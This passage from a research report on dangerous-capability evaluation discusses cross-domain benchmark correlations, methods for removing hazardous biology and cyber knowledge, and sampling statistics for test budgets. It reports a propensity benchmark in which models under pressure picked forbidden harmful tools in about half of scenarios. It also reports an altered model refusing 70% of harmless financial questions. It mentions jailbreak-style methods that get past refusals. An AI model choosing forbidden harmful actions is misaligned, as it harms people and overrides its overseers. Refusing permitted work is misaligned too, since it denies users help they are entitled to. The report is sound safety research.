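| 0.90 | 44% | 1% | Under 0.01% |

(Epoch AI's 0.68 is a rank correlation. For normally distributed scores it corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.70, which hardly changes the results.)

An average score in A is weak evidence about B, but a poor score is much more reassuring. At a correlation of 0.68, a model one standard deviation below average in A has only about a 1% chance of being high in B. The very small figures in the last column shouldn't be taken literally, because they depend on the normal distribution holding at its extremes, where a specialised model is most likely to depart from it.

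The same assumptions show how well a test in A would work as a test for B. If danger begins at one standard deviation above average in both channels, about half of the models that are dangerous in B will also be above the threshold in A. A perfect biology test would therefore have a sensitivity of roughly 0.5 when used as a cyber test. That is much better than no test, but few people would accept a dedicated cyber test that missed half of the dangerous models.

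### Comparing old models with new ones

Even a correlation of 0.68 may be too optimistic for a developer assessing a new model. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks tend to correlate more strongly when they cover models with a wide range of release dates. METR's time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank Opus 4.5 higher. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other tests.

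An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half of the models are old and average 30 points on each of two tests, and half are new and average 70 on each. Within each group, scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a model's result on one test does not help predict its result on the other. The correlation across all the models is still 0.8, because the gap between the groups accounts for 400 of the 500 units of variance in each test. An evaluator who relied on that figure to compare two new models would be misled.

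The wider comparison can still help in deciding when to test a neglected channel again, because when one ability has improved greatly over several years, others have probably improved too. It is less useful to a developer about to release a flagship model, who already knows that the model is more capable than GPT-2 but not whether a model that is ordinary in biology by this year's standards could be exceptional in cyber.

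Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for changes over time by analysing models from different periods separately. The analysis used four benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, and HumanEval for coding.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
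| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer links the fall from 92% to 64% to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and do especially well at difficult mathematics. If that is right, general capability predicted untested abilities better in 2023 than it does now. By the earlier calculation, an evaluator could almost rule out a high score in B for a model that was average in A if the correlation were 0.90, but could infer very little if it were 0.43.

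But the 64% comes from only four models. With so few, the first component would usually explain more than half the variance even if the scores were completely unrelated, so the figure doesn't show whether the general factor is weaker or absent. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm the apparent two-factor structure in this period. Saturation may also have lowered the figure. Once most models score near the top of a test, the remaining differences are small and partly noise, so correlations with other tests fall even if the underlying abilities are still correlated.

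The first component's share also depends on the number of benchmarks. If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, it is 63% for four benchmarks and 51% for forty. Krakauer's lowest figure and Epoch AI's "about half" may therefore describe general factors of similar strength.

Analysing all the models together hides most of the change. For the 22 models with complete results on the four benchmarks, the first component's share is 93%. It fell to 81% when Krakauer removed the straight-line improvement over time from each benchmark, which meant comparing models with what was typical for their release dates. When the analysis covered 19 models and included GPQA Diamond as a fifth benchmark, the same adjustment reduced the share from 90% to 77% and the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71. Time therefore inflates the correlations but doesn't account for most of them. Models that are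 good for their release date at one of these tasks still tend to be good for their date at the others.

Krakauer's further argument for hidden specialisation is less convincing. After removing the first component from the five benchmarks, Krakauer found that the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24 and that seven were negative. But the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in that component, so removing it forces each model's remaining scores to add up to nearly zero. If those remaining scores have similar variances across benchmarks, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Difficult mathematics still correlates positively with difficult science, and school-level arithmetic with coding.

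Model size may explain much of the correlation that remains after correcting for time, since developers release small and large models in the same year. Kearns (2025) analyzed results from a public leaderboard in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, and concluded that standard factor analysis produces a dominant factor that appears to be a proxy for size. If so, a trigger based on computing power would capture much of what a general index does, at less cost. Neither would help much in distinguishing two flagship models of similar size and release date, and no published correlation is restricted to such similar models.

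### One deep ability or many separate ones

The variation left after the general factor gives some idea of how models specialise. Epoch AI found a second component that was only just larger than random data would produce. Its weights were positive mainly for tasks in which a model operates a computer or carries out long jobs, and negative for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the "Claudiness" in the title, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

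Ho and colleagues compared models' actual scores with those their index predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues consider this only weak evidence that developers optimise for different things, but it shows that two models with similar index scores can have different strengths.

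Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one component accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, many separate abilities each require their own work, but scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them all. Benchmark results would look much the same in either case.

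The difference matters for dangerous capabilities. In a deep world, an index based on harmless tasks would track hazardous abilities too. In a contingent world, the correlations exist because developers train for the tasks on the benchmarks. Hardly any customers want help releasing a pathogen, so developers have little reason to train for it, and abilities like that might lag behind the index and cause false alarms. The index could also miss a danger if a developer invested heavily in a legitimate skill close to a dangerous one. Work on drug design, for example, might improve a model's ability to make toxic chemicals while barely changing its general score. A change in commercial priorities could also break a correlation that had held for years.

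Epoch AI regards the second component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be better evidence, although that training could also improve performance on unrelated tasks. Researchers could test the explanation by checking whether models' scores on an unusual benchmark, which they hadn't seen in training, follow the general factor. Outsiders can't easily do this because they don't know what the training data contained. Developers do know, and some have private tests of hazardous abilities that they might be able to use.

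### Evidence from hazardous channels

The correlations so far come almost entirely from ordinary benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so using it to judge hacking ability means extrapolating from other subjects. Epoch AI has also built a separate cyber index with 34 additional benchmarks. Comparing a model's cyber score with its general score can reveal a sudden jump in hacking ability, or a family of models whose hacking ability is unusual for its general score. The comparison can't show whether cyber has been improving faster than everything else for years, because Epoch AI scales each specialised index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one.

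Claude Mythos Preview appears to have been a jump in cyber capability. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks puts the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. These leads would be good evidence of a gain specific to cyber tasks if the models' general ability had stayed on trend. The analysis doesn't establish this, because it compares Mythos Preview with earlier cyber results, not with its own performance in other subjects. A broad improvement could have produced the same result.

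Capability gains may be localised within cyber as well. Epoch AI distinguishes finding a flaw in software from developing an exploit, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, where Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance. The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 organisations, serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 baseline, but the programme that gave companies access to the model also included up to $100 million in usage credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a code library that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

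In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave twelve commercial models multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry and estimated their ability in each subject with a form of item response theory. The rank correlation between the two sets of estimates is about 0.70, close to Epoch AI's figure for the correlation between different categories of ordinary benchmark.

Much of that agreement comes from the three oldest models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, which have the three lowest scores in both subjects. For the other nine models, the correlation is only about 0.30, mainly because Claude Opus 4.8 ranks ninth of the twelve in biology and second in chemistry. Without it, the correlation for the remaining eight is 0.67. With so few models, one unusual result can greatly change how well biology scores appear to predict chemistry scores.

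The four OpenAI models in this sample rank in the same order in both subjects. This mildly supports OpenAI's use of biology tests as a guide to chemistry, although the models span several generations and would probably rank that way anyway. For Opus 4.8, the biology results would have been a poor guide to chemistry. The data are also only a rough guide to dangerous knowledge. Jin and colleagues note that most of their questions concern prerequisite science and only 304 are specific to hazards. Filters may also have lowered some of the scores.

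*FUSE* was designed mainly to compare stages of misuse within the chemical and biological domain. The researchers measured a model's knowledge, how well its safeguards held up over a long conversation, and how usable its harmful answers were when it complied (severity). Across the twelve models, the rank correlation was 0.56 between knowledge and safeguards, 0.47 between knowledge and severity, and 0.33 between safeguards and severity. The confidence intervals are very wide (for 0.47, −0.22 to 0.85), and none of the correlations is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

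These low figures don't show that dangerous capabilities are localised in particular channels. All three measures come from the same domain, and the strength of a product's safeguards is not a capability of the model. They do suggest that capability alone is a poor guide to what a user could get from a released product. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical average knowledge scores, but their safeguard scores were 30 points apart on a 100-point scale. (Here too, provider-side filtering complicates the comparison, because an empty reply counts as a successful defence.)

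General capability may be even less useful for predicting what a model will do on its own initiative. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) placed models in simulated jobs involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or self-proliferation. Each model had a safe tool and a forbidden, harmful one that would complete the same task. The safe tool always failed, and the pressure to finish the job gradually increased. The tools supplied the dangerous skills, so the test measured the model's choices rather than its ability to carry out an attack unaided.

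On average, models used the harmful tool in 46.9% of scenarios by the time pressure reached its maximum, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 79.0%. These rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, where the safe option usually works. Sehwag and colleagues found that a model's weaknesses were often concentrated in particular domains, and that its general capability was "largely decoupled" from its propensity to choose harmful actions. This suggests that an index of general capability would have given little warning of the unauthorised attacks of summer 2026.

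## Whether hazardous knowledge sits in separable parts of a model

Benchmark scores can show that two abilities rise together, but not whether they depend on the same parts of a model. Researchers test this by disabling parts of the model and seeing what it can no longer do. If a developer can delete hazardous biology knowledge before release without damaging other abilities, evaluators will be testing a model that is good at nearly everything except that subject. Deletion will either damage other abilities or leave some of the knowledge behind if the same parameters also serve other subjects.

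### Disabling a part and measuring the loss

Researchers choose a part of the model, such as a layer or a scattered set of parameters, and measure the model's scores on the target knowledge and on a range of other tasks. They then disable that part, usually by deleting it or setting its parameters to zero, and repeat the measurements. The knowledge is localised in that part's weights to the extent that the target score drops sharply while the other scores barely change.

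WMDP scores need to be compared with chance, which is about 25% because each question has four answers. A fall from 83% to 32% therefore removes almost nine tenths of the model's score above chance. Researchers also need to disable a random part of the same size as a control, to check whether any damage of that extent would have the same effect.

A small loss of capability after disabling one part of a model is harder to interpret. The part may contain none of the knowledge, or the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. If the model has two complete copies, a researcher who disabled them one at a time would see no change and wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

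### Where a fact can be read and where it can be changed

It is easier to find information in one part of a model than to show that it is nowhere else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, describes how researchers in the late 2010s catalogued the information they could extract from a network's activations, the values it computes while processing text. The survey cautions that researchers still need to consider what they can legitimately conclude from such findings.

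Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found an example of the problem in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used a method called causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. For example, given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle" reduces that to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations at a few adjacent layers, leave the rest of the run noisy, and measure how far the probability recovers. A large recovery means that those layers carry information about the fact.

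They next tried to overwrite each fact with a false one by editing one layer at a time. If a fact sat only where tracing found it, edits should have worked best there. But at layer 6, the editing method's default, the correlation between tracing results and successful edits was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and the tracing results explained another 0.1%.

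Tracing predicted edit success poorly partly because the edits worked almost everywhere. Average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little failure to predict. That can't be the whole explanation, because across four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation in edit success.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so, and that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up in others. They left testing this hypothesis to later work, and their evidence comes from short statements of ordinary facts in small models. Still, it gives a developer good reason not to assume that deleting the layers where pathogen facts are easiest to read would remove those facts.

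### Moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts

A developer can also try to create a separable part, as Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) did in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* with a method they call REX. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, or experts, and a router picks a few to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Two of their three models, Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, have 256 experts per layer and use eight at a time. The third, Gemma 4, has 128 per layer.

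The method starts from a fully trained model:

1. The researchers count how often the router sends hazardous text and general text to each expert. In every layer they copy the eight experts with the largest difference, then weaken the originals.
2. They train the model further on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the copies, and general text can change only the original experts, which have to manage without the copies.
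3. Penalties during this training push the router to send hazardous text to the copies and to keep general text away from them.
4. The researchers delete the copies. They then clean up the remaining experts with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal signals for hazardous text.

The method only loosely "moves" the knowledge, because in four of the six experiments (three models, each with biology and cybersecurity) the researchers kept the copies fixed during step 2. In those four, the method duplicated experts, weakened the originals and shifted routing to the copies. On hazardous text, the share of routing that went to the copies rose from 17–27% to 65–76% in biology and from 15–22% to 35–47% in cybersecurity.

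Removing the copies lowered WMDP scores by 9.5 to 48.4 points, depending on the model and subject. Across 48 comparisons on four general benchmarks, the median change was 0.6 points. On Intern-S2, removing the copies lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen ordinary experts lowered it only to 78.9%. This supports the claim that these particular experts mattered.

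But the headline figures compare two versions of a model that had both already gone through steps 1 to 3 and the clean-up. The comparison with the original model looks different:

| Model and subject | WMDP, original model | WMDP, copies removed | WMDP, after clean-up as well | Final change in neighbouring subjects | Final change in other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | −20.0 | −2.7 |
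| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | −20.5 | −1.2 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | −21.7 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3.5, cyber | 57.6% | 43.2% | 28.2% | −23.3 | −1.1 |
| Intern-S2, cyber | 58.9% | 45.1% | 26.3% | −15.3 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 4, cyber | 50.8% | 48.1% | 29.4% | −22.4 | −1.8 |

(The last two columns give percentage points on MMLU, the exam-style benchmark. The neighbouring subjects are ten in biology and health, or four in computer science.)

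Before the clean-up, removing the copies lowered scores by only 1.5 to 18.9 points, so most of the hazardous knowledge that WMDP measures was still in the rest of the model. In biology, the cleaned Qwen3.5 model scores 32.4% without the copies and 80.8% with them. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that the copies store the knowledge, but the copies may also partly bypass the scrambling and let the model use facts that remain elsewhere. The scores don't show how much each explanation contributes, so the 48.4-point difference probably overestimates what the copies alone contained.

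The median of 0.6 also obscures losses in subjects close to the target. Biology and health make up 15% of MMLU's questions, so a 20-point loss there lowers the overall score by only about three points. In one case, removing Gemma 4's cyber copies lowered its scores by 9.5 points on both cyber questions and GSM8K, an unrelated test of school mathematics, although later training restored most of its mathematics performance.

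REX shows that a developer can make some hazardous knowledge separable, though with a noticeable loss of performance in neighbouring subjects. It doesn't show that the knowledge was separate to begin with. The researchers developed the method because they think hazardous and general knowledge share parameters in an ordinary model.

### A shared mechanism for producing harmful responses

An April 2026 study seems at first to point the other way. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the parameters behind harmful answers in three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For each parameter W they calculated

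W × ∂L/∂W,

where L measures how unlikely the model is to produce a given harmful response. The result estimates how L would change if they set the parameter to zero. They picked the parameters that did most to support harmful responses, excluded those that also mattered for harmless tasks, and set the rest of the selection to zero.

The selected parameters made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. Disabling them sharply reduced harmful responses, even when the researchers used techniques that normally get past a model's refusals. General abilities mostly remained intact, with the largest drop in following instructions. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen parameters with similar magnitudes had essentially no effect.

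The parameters also overlapped across types of harm. The researchers identified a set from malware requests alone, after removing requests that also involved the type of harm they meant to test. Disabling that set substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. Sets found from two harmful categories shared many parameters, while a harmful set shared almost none with a set for answering trivia questions.

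This concerns how a model produces harmful responses, not its knowledge of the facts in them. The altered models could still recognise a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it, and a little further training largely restored their harmful answers. When the researchers tried to remove factual recall by the same method, they couldn't separate it cleanly, and other abilities declined roughly in proportion. So the two studies are compatible. A model may use the same mechanism to turn what it knows into a harmful answer on any subject, while its facts about viruses and networks are spread widely through the parameters.

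The common mechanism also comes partly from training. For the same small loss in trivia accuracy, the researchers cut harmful responses by 92% in the safety-trained version of Llama 3.1, but by only 48% in the version without that training. They found a similar contrast in other model families, and among the Qwen models they compared, the mechanism was more separable in larger ones. A developer that changes its safety training may therefore change how separable the mechanism is without changing what the model knows.

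The finding is more relevant to tests of safeguards than to tests of capability. If a way to get past refusals works for malware, evaluators should suspect that it works for other harms too, but they still have to test separately whether the model knows enough about each subject to give a dangerous answer. The study's five categories leave out biological weapons. The researchers also claim only that the parameters are necessary for harmful responses, not sufficient, since a model stripped of all its other parameters couldn't produce anything.

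### Keeping the knowledge out during training

Developers can try to keep a model from learning something by removing it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. A simple search first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. The weaker filter used a small AI classifier in the final phase of training to keep documents that the search had flagged unnecessarily. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

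The filtered models did much worse on hazardous biology questions, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material far better than models given other safeguards after training. This is indirect evidence about localisation, because there was never a part to remove, but it shows that a model can lack one body of facts and still do well at other things. However, the models were small, and the researchers stopped training when the unfiltered one got about half of the WMDP biology questions right. It is an open question whether the result holds for a far more capable model, which might work out some of the missing facts from its other knowledge.

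Filtering the training data produces only a model without the hazardous knowledge. In late 2025, Igor Shilov and colleagues published SGTM, a method that can produce versions with and without that knowledge. As Jin and colleagues describe SGTM, hazardous text updates only a designated set of parameters during initial training, and the developer then removes that set. GRAM, a 2026 method, similarly uses a modular design to control access to capabilities. Both methods require training a model from scratch.

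Starting the separation early in training seems to matter. When Jin and colleagues applied SGTM's parameter-update rule to their already trained Intern-S2 model and then removed the copies, the model still scored 68.4% on biology. The full REX method lowered the score only to 64.3% before the clean-up. The knowledge had already spread to parameters that neither version removed.

### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

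WMDP is a closed-book test, so the model has to answer from memory. Someone who wants to cause harm can instead paste a scientific paper into the prompt, or give the model a search tool to find it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. They added circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing of harmful text breaks down. This complemented the filtering, but none of the defences they tested withstood supplied text combined with further training.

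A simple invented example shows why an open-book test can give such a different result. Suppose a model's score in a subject is its reasoning skill multiplied by the share of the necessary facts it has. The same reasoning skill applies to every subject, but each subject requires its own facts.

| Model | Reasoning | Biology facts | Cyber facts | Biology score | Cyber score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
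| Weak | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Strong | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Strong, after removal of biology facts | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| The same model with the facts in its prompt | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The two unaltered models differ only in reasoning, so their biology and cyber scores rise together, and the ability is not localised in tasks. The biology facts are perfectly localised in a different sense, in weights, because the developer can remove them without affecting cyber. This is why, in the last row, the removal took away the facts but left the skill needed to use them.

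Removing hazardous knowledge from a model can still be worthwhile, because an attacker without the model's help has to know which documents to look for, and no document contains the tacit part of laboratory work. Under the bottleneck argument, removing facts blocks an attacker only if the attacker can't get those facts elsewhere. Removal is therefore a weak protection when the facts are in published papers and a stronger one when they are classified or unwritten, though a model trained on public text is less likely to have learned classified or unwritten facts.

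### Sampling for each combination

The two kinds of localisation give four combinations, each of which calls for a different sample of tests.

| | Localised in weights | Not localised in weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Localised in tasks** | Test every channel separately. After a removal, concentrate on the target and its neighbours, and check the other channels more briefly. | Test every channel separately. After any attempt at removal, repeat the tests in all of them, because the change may have affected shared parameters. |
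| **Not localised in tasks** | Before a removal, use a broad index and tests in a few channels to estimate the rest. Afterwards, test the altered channel directly, because other scores no longer predict it. | Use a broad index and tests in a few channels. After any attempt at removal, look for damage to general ability and for target knowledge that the model still has but no longer shows. |

Real models fall between these cells. Scores in different channels tend to rise together, but the link is loose enough that a score in one channel can poorly predict the score in another. The internal studies suggest that facts in an ordinary model lie nearer the right-hand column, and that developers can move some of them towards the left with methods such as REX or SGTM.

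Successfully removing hazardous knowledge also changes how a model's scores on different tests relate to each other. The cleaned version of Qwen3.5 scores 32.4% on hazardous biology and 77.2% on MMLU, a combination that would be very odd in an ordinary model. An evaluator who applied correlations from unaltered models to the general score would overestimate what the model remembers about pathogens, which at worst leads to an unnecessary restriction. An evaluator who applied them to the biology score might conclude that the model was probably weak at hacking too, even though nobody had removed any hacking knowledge. The second error is more dangerous, and a developer that has just removed biology knowledge is especially likely to have a reassuring biology result to show.

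### What to test after a removal

Testing whether the targeted knowledge is gone requires questions that the removal didn't depend on. Jin and colleagues used the text collections that accompany WMDP to decide what to remove, and WMDP itself to check the result. O'Brien and colleagues likewise drew their list of terms from WMDP's biology collection. Because WMDP's biology questions concentrate on transmissible agents, a model could pass while retaining knowledge of other dangerous agents. A model may also find the right option in a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, without knowing the fact. O'Brien and colleagues prepared versions of the questions that make this harder.

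On Intern-S2, the clean-up method alone reduced the hazardous biology score to 33.3%, close to the 29.6% that the full REX method achieved. But the model still scored 85.8% in neighbouring biology and health subjects, compared with 68.2% after REX. This retained knowledge makes the model more useful to a medical student, but it should also make evaluators more suspicious, since it might help a user reconstruct what was removed.

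Disabling parameters can also change a model's behaviour on topics that don't seem related to the target. After Orgad and colleagues disabled the parameters behind harmful responses, Llama 3.1 refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%. The researchers think this happened because financial advice is close to requests that models learn to refuse. A general benchmark would not have revealed the change, and a test that counts refusals as failures would have recorded it as lost knowledge.

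Channels that the developer didn't mean to change need at least a brief test. The REX study covers biology and cyber, but it doesn't report how removing biology knowledge affected hacking ability, or the reverse. The small changes in unrelated MMLU subjects suggest the effect would be modest. Gemma 4's loss in mathematics is a reason to check anyway, and the check takes little extra work if the developer already has a cyber test for the unaltered model.

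To test open-book use, evaluators can give the altered model and the original the same questions under three conditions: with no help, with a relevant passage in the prompt, and with a search tool that the model must use itself. If the altered model does much worse than the original without help but just as well with the passage, removing the knowledge protects only against people who can't find the passage. A fourth condition, with an irrelevant passage of the same length, would show whether the extra text alone changes the score. Some tasks should also require the model to combine several papers into a plan, which is harder than copying an answer out of a paragraph.

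These results apply only to the version that evaluators tested. REX produces two models from one training run, a full one for authorised users and a reduced one for the public, and a clean result for the public model is no evidence about the full one. Later training can also restore some of what a developer removed, even when the new material is unrelated to the hazardous subject. Less of the removed knowledge returned with REX than with the other unlearning methods in the comparison, but its biology scores still rose, so evaluators should test the model after its final round of training.

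## How to divide a limited testing budget among channels

Evaluators who repeated every test after every change to a model would soon run out of time, money and access, so they have to decide how much of a fixed budget each channel gets. The arguments for depth, for breadth and for relying on general capability each hold in some circumstances, and one procedure can make use of all of them:

1. List the threat channels, and the conditions that might matter in each, such as the user's skill and the tools available.
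2. Judge how severe the harm in each channel could be, and how likely the model is to be dangerous there.
3. Estimate how far danger in one channel goes together with danger in the others.
4. Give every channel a minimum number of test runs.
5. Spend most of what remains where severity and uncertainty are greatest.
6. Follow warning signs with deeper tests.
7. Publish the results, along with what nobody tested.

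Most of the statistical tools for dividing a testing budget are decades old. The judgements about severity, probability and dependence are much less reliable, so it helps to know how much each one changes the allocation.

### One thorough test or five cheap ones

In the earlier example, each of five channels has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Suppose the budget pays for either one perfect test of a single channel or five cheaper tests, one per channel, each with a sensitivity of 80%. No test raises a false alarm, and every test that is run finds no danger.

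If the channels are independent, the perfect test leaves a 34% chance that at least one of them is dangerous. Each cheap test lowers the chance in its own channel from 10% to 2.2%, so the five together leave a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.022)⁵, or about 10%.

The channels are probably not independent. A simple way to represent this is to give some probability to a "shared" case, in which the model is dangerous in all five channels or in none, and to treat the channels as independent otherwise. If the shared case has a probability of 50%, a clean result from the perfect test removes all the risk in that case and leaves 34% in the independent case, or 17% overall. For the cheap tests, the prior probability that a model is dangerous in at least one channel and still passes all five tests is about 3.4%. The probability that any model passes all five is 78%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives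 a remaining risk of about 4%.

| Chance that all channels share one state | Risk left by one perfect test | Risk left by five tests at 80% sensitivity | Sensitivity above which five tests do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34% | 10% | About 21% |
| 50% | 17% | 4% | About 26% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% to 2% | None |

The range in the last row depends on why tests miss dangerous capabilities. If each test misses them for its own reasons, a model that is dangerous in every channel will almost never pass all five. If one cause, such as weak elicitation, makes all the tests miss together, five tests detect no more than one would, and the risk stays at about 2%. The other rows assume separate causes. With a common cause, the 10% in the top row becomes 12%.

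The 21% figure comes from setting the two risks equal. With independent channels and a sensitivity of *s*, five tests leave the same risk as one perfect test when

(1 − 0.1s)⁵ = 0.9,

which gives s ≈ 0.21. A test that misses nearly four out of five dangerous models is a very poor test, yet five of them would match a perfect test of one channel.

It is hard to say which row is closest to reality. In the earlier calculation with a correlation of 0.68, about half of the models dangerous in one channel would also be dangerous in another, which corresponds to a roughly 40% chance that the channels share one state. The link between channels is probably weaker among flagship models of the same generation.

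The comparison assumes that five cheap tests cost the same in total as one perfect test. But each new channel needs its own experts and tasks, so the budget may not cover five. Even so, if the channels are independent, three tests at 80% sensitivity would leave a 24% risk and two would leave 30%, both less than the 34% left by one perfect test.

The assumption of equal severity matters more. Suppose harm through biology would be ten times as bad as harm through any other channel, and evaluators want to reduce expected harm, not just the chance of any danger. One perfect biology test would then be better than the cheap tests unless their sensitivity were above about 74%. With equal severities, that threshold is 22%. A developer who thinks biology is much the worst channel therefore has a reasonable case for concentrating its tests there, but the case depends on that judgement.

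### What a run of failures can rule out

A broad suite gives a less precise result in each channel. Suppose a model makes *n* independent attempts at dangerous tasks in one channel and fails every time. The highest success rate still consistent with this, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3 divided by *n*. After 600 failures, evaluators can rule out a success rate above about 0.5%. If they spread the 600 runs over six channels, the 100 failures in each rule out only rates above 3%. There are also now six chances for a bound to be wrong. To be 95% confident in all six at once, evaluators have to settle for a bound of 4.7% per channel.

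Whether a small success rate matters depends on how often an attacker can try, as in the earlier lateral-movement example. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 10% if the true success rate is 0.5% per attempt, and about 46% if it is 3%. An evaluator who needs to exclude small success rates in a severe channel therefore needs many runs.

But a small sample is good at revealing a large surprise. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one success.

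| True success rate | 20 runs | 60 runs | 100 runs | 600 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 63% | Over 99% |

Twenty runs in a neglected channel would therefore almost certainly reveal a model that succeeds a fifth of the time. That is the main reason for a minimum sample, and evaluators can set its size by deciding how large a surprise they are unwilling to miss. (The table covers only bad luck in sampling. If the tasks are unsuitable or the elicitation is weak, more runs won't help.)

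The runs also have to be independent, but they rarely are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, illustrates the problem using reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong, so evaluators learn less from ten questions about one passage than from ten questions about ten passages. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which measures how much answers within a group vary together and widens the margin of error accordingly.

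On DROP, a reading test of this kind, the ordinary standard error was 0.44 points and the clustered one was 1.34, about three times as large. Since a standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, each DROP question gave only about a ninth as much information as an independent one would have. On MGSM, which has the same school mathematics questions in many languages, the two standard errors were 0.86 and 1.62. On RACE-H, correcting for clustering made little difference. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for comparing evaluations that can do these calculations.

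If dangerous-capability tasks were as closely related as the DROP questions, 600 failures would count as about 65 and would exclude only success rates above 4.5%. If the 600 runs were 30 attempts at each of 20 tasks, and the model either always or never solved a given task, the sample would be worth only 20 runs and the bound would rise to 14%. Clustered standard errors can't account for this when every run fails, because the scores don't vary and the formula gives a margin of error of zero. Evaluators would have to estimate how closely the runs are related from easier tasks or from other models.

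Repeating the same task soon brings diminishing returns. In Miller's example, in which tasks range evenly from impossible to certain, making two attempts at each task instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and making four reduces it by half. No number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks. Repeats are more valuable when the model has a small chance on every task, which is also when a patient attacker benefits from retrying.

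### Stratified sampling and Neyman allocation

Evaluators can divide tests among threat channels the way pollsters divide interviews among regions. In *stratified sampling*, pollsters split the population into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. This guarantees that a small region gets some interviews, which a simple random sample doesn't. They then combine the results in proportion to the size of each group.

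The statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule in 1934 for dividing the sample so that the overall average is as precise as possible. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, apply it to the evaluation of AI models. If stratum *h* contains N(h) items and the results within it have a standard deviation of S(h), its sample size should be proportional to

N(h) × S(h).

Each stratum adds an amount proportional to N(h)² × S(h)² / n(h) to the variance of the estimate, where N(h) is the number of items in the stratum, S(h) is the standard deviation of their results, and n(h) is the number of items sampled. A large sample therefore reduces the variance most in a stratum that is big or has very mixed results. If every item in a stratum gave the same result, sampling one would be enough.

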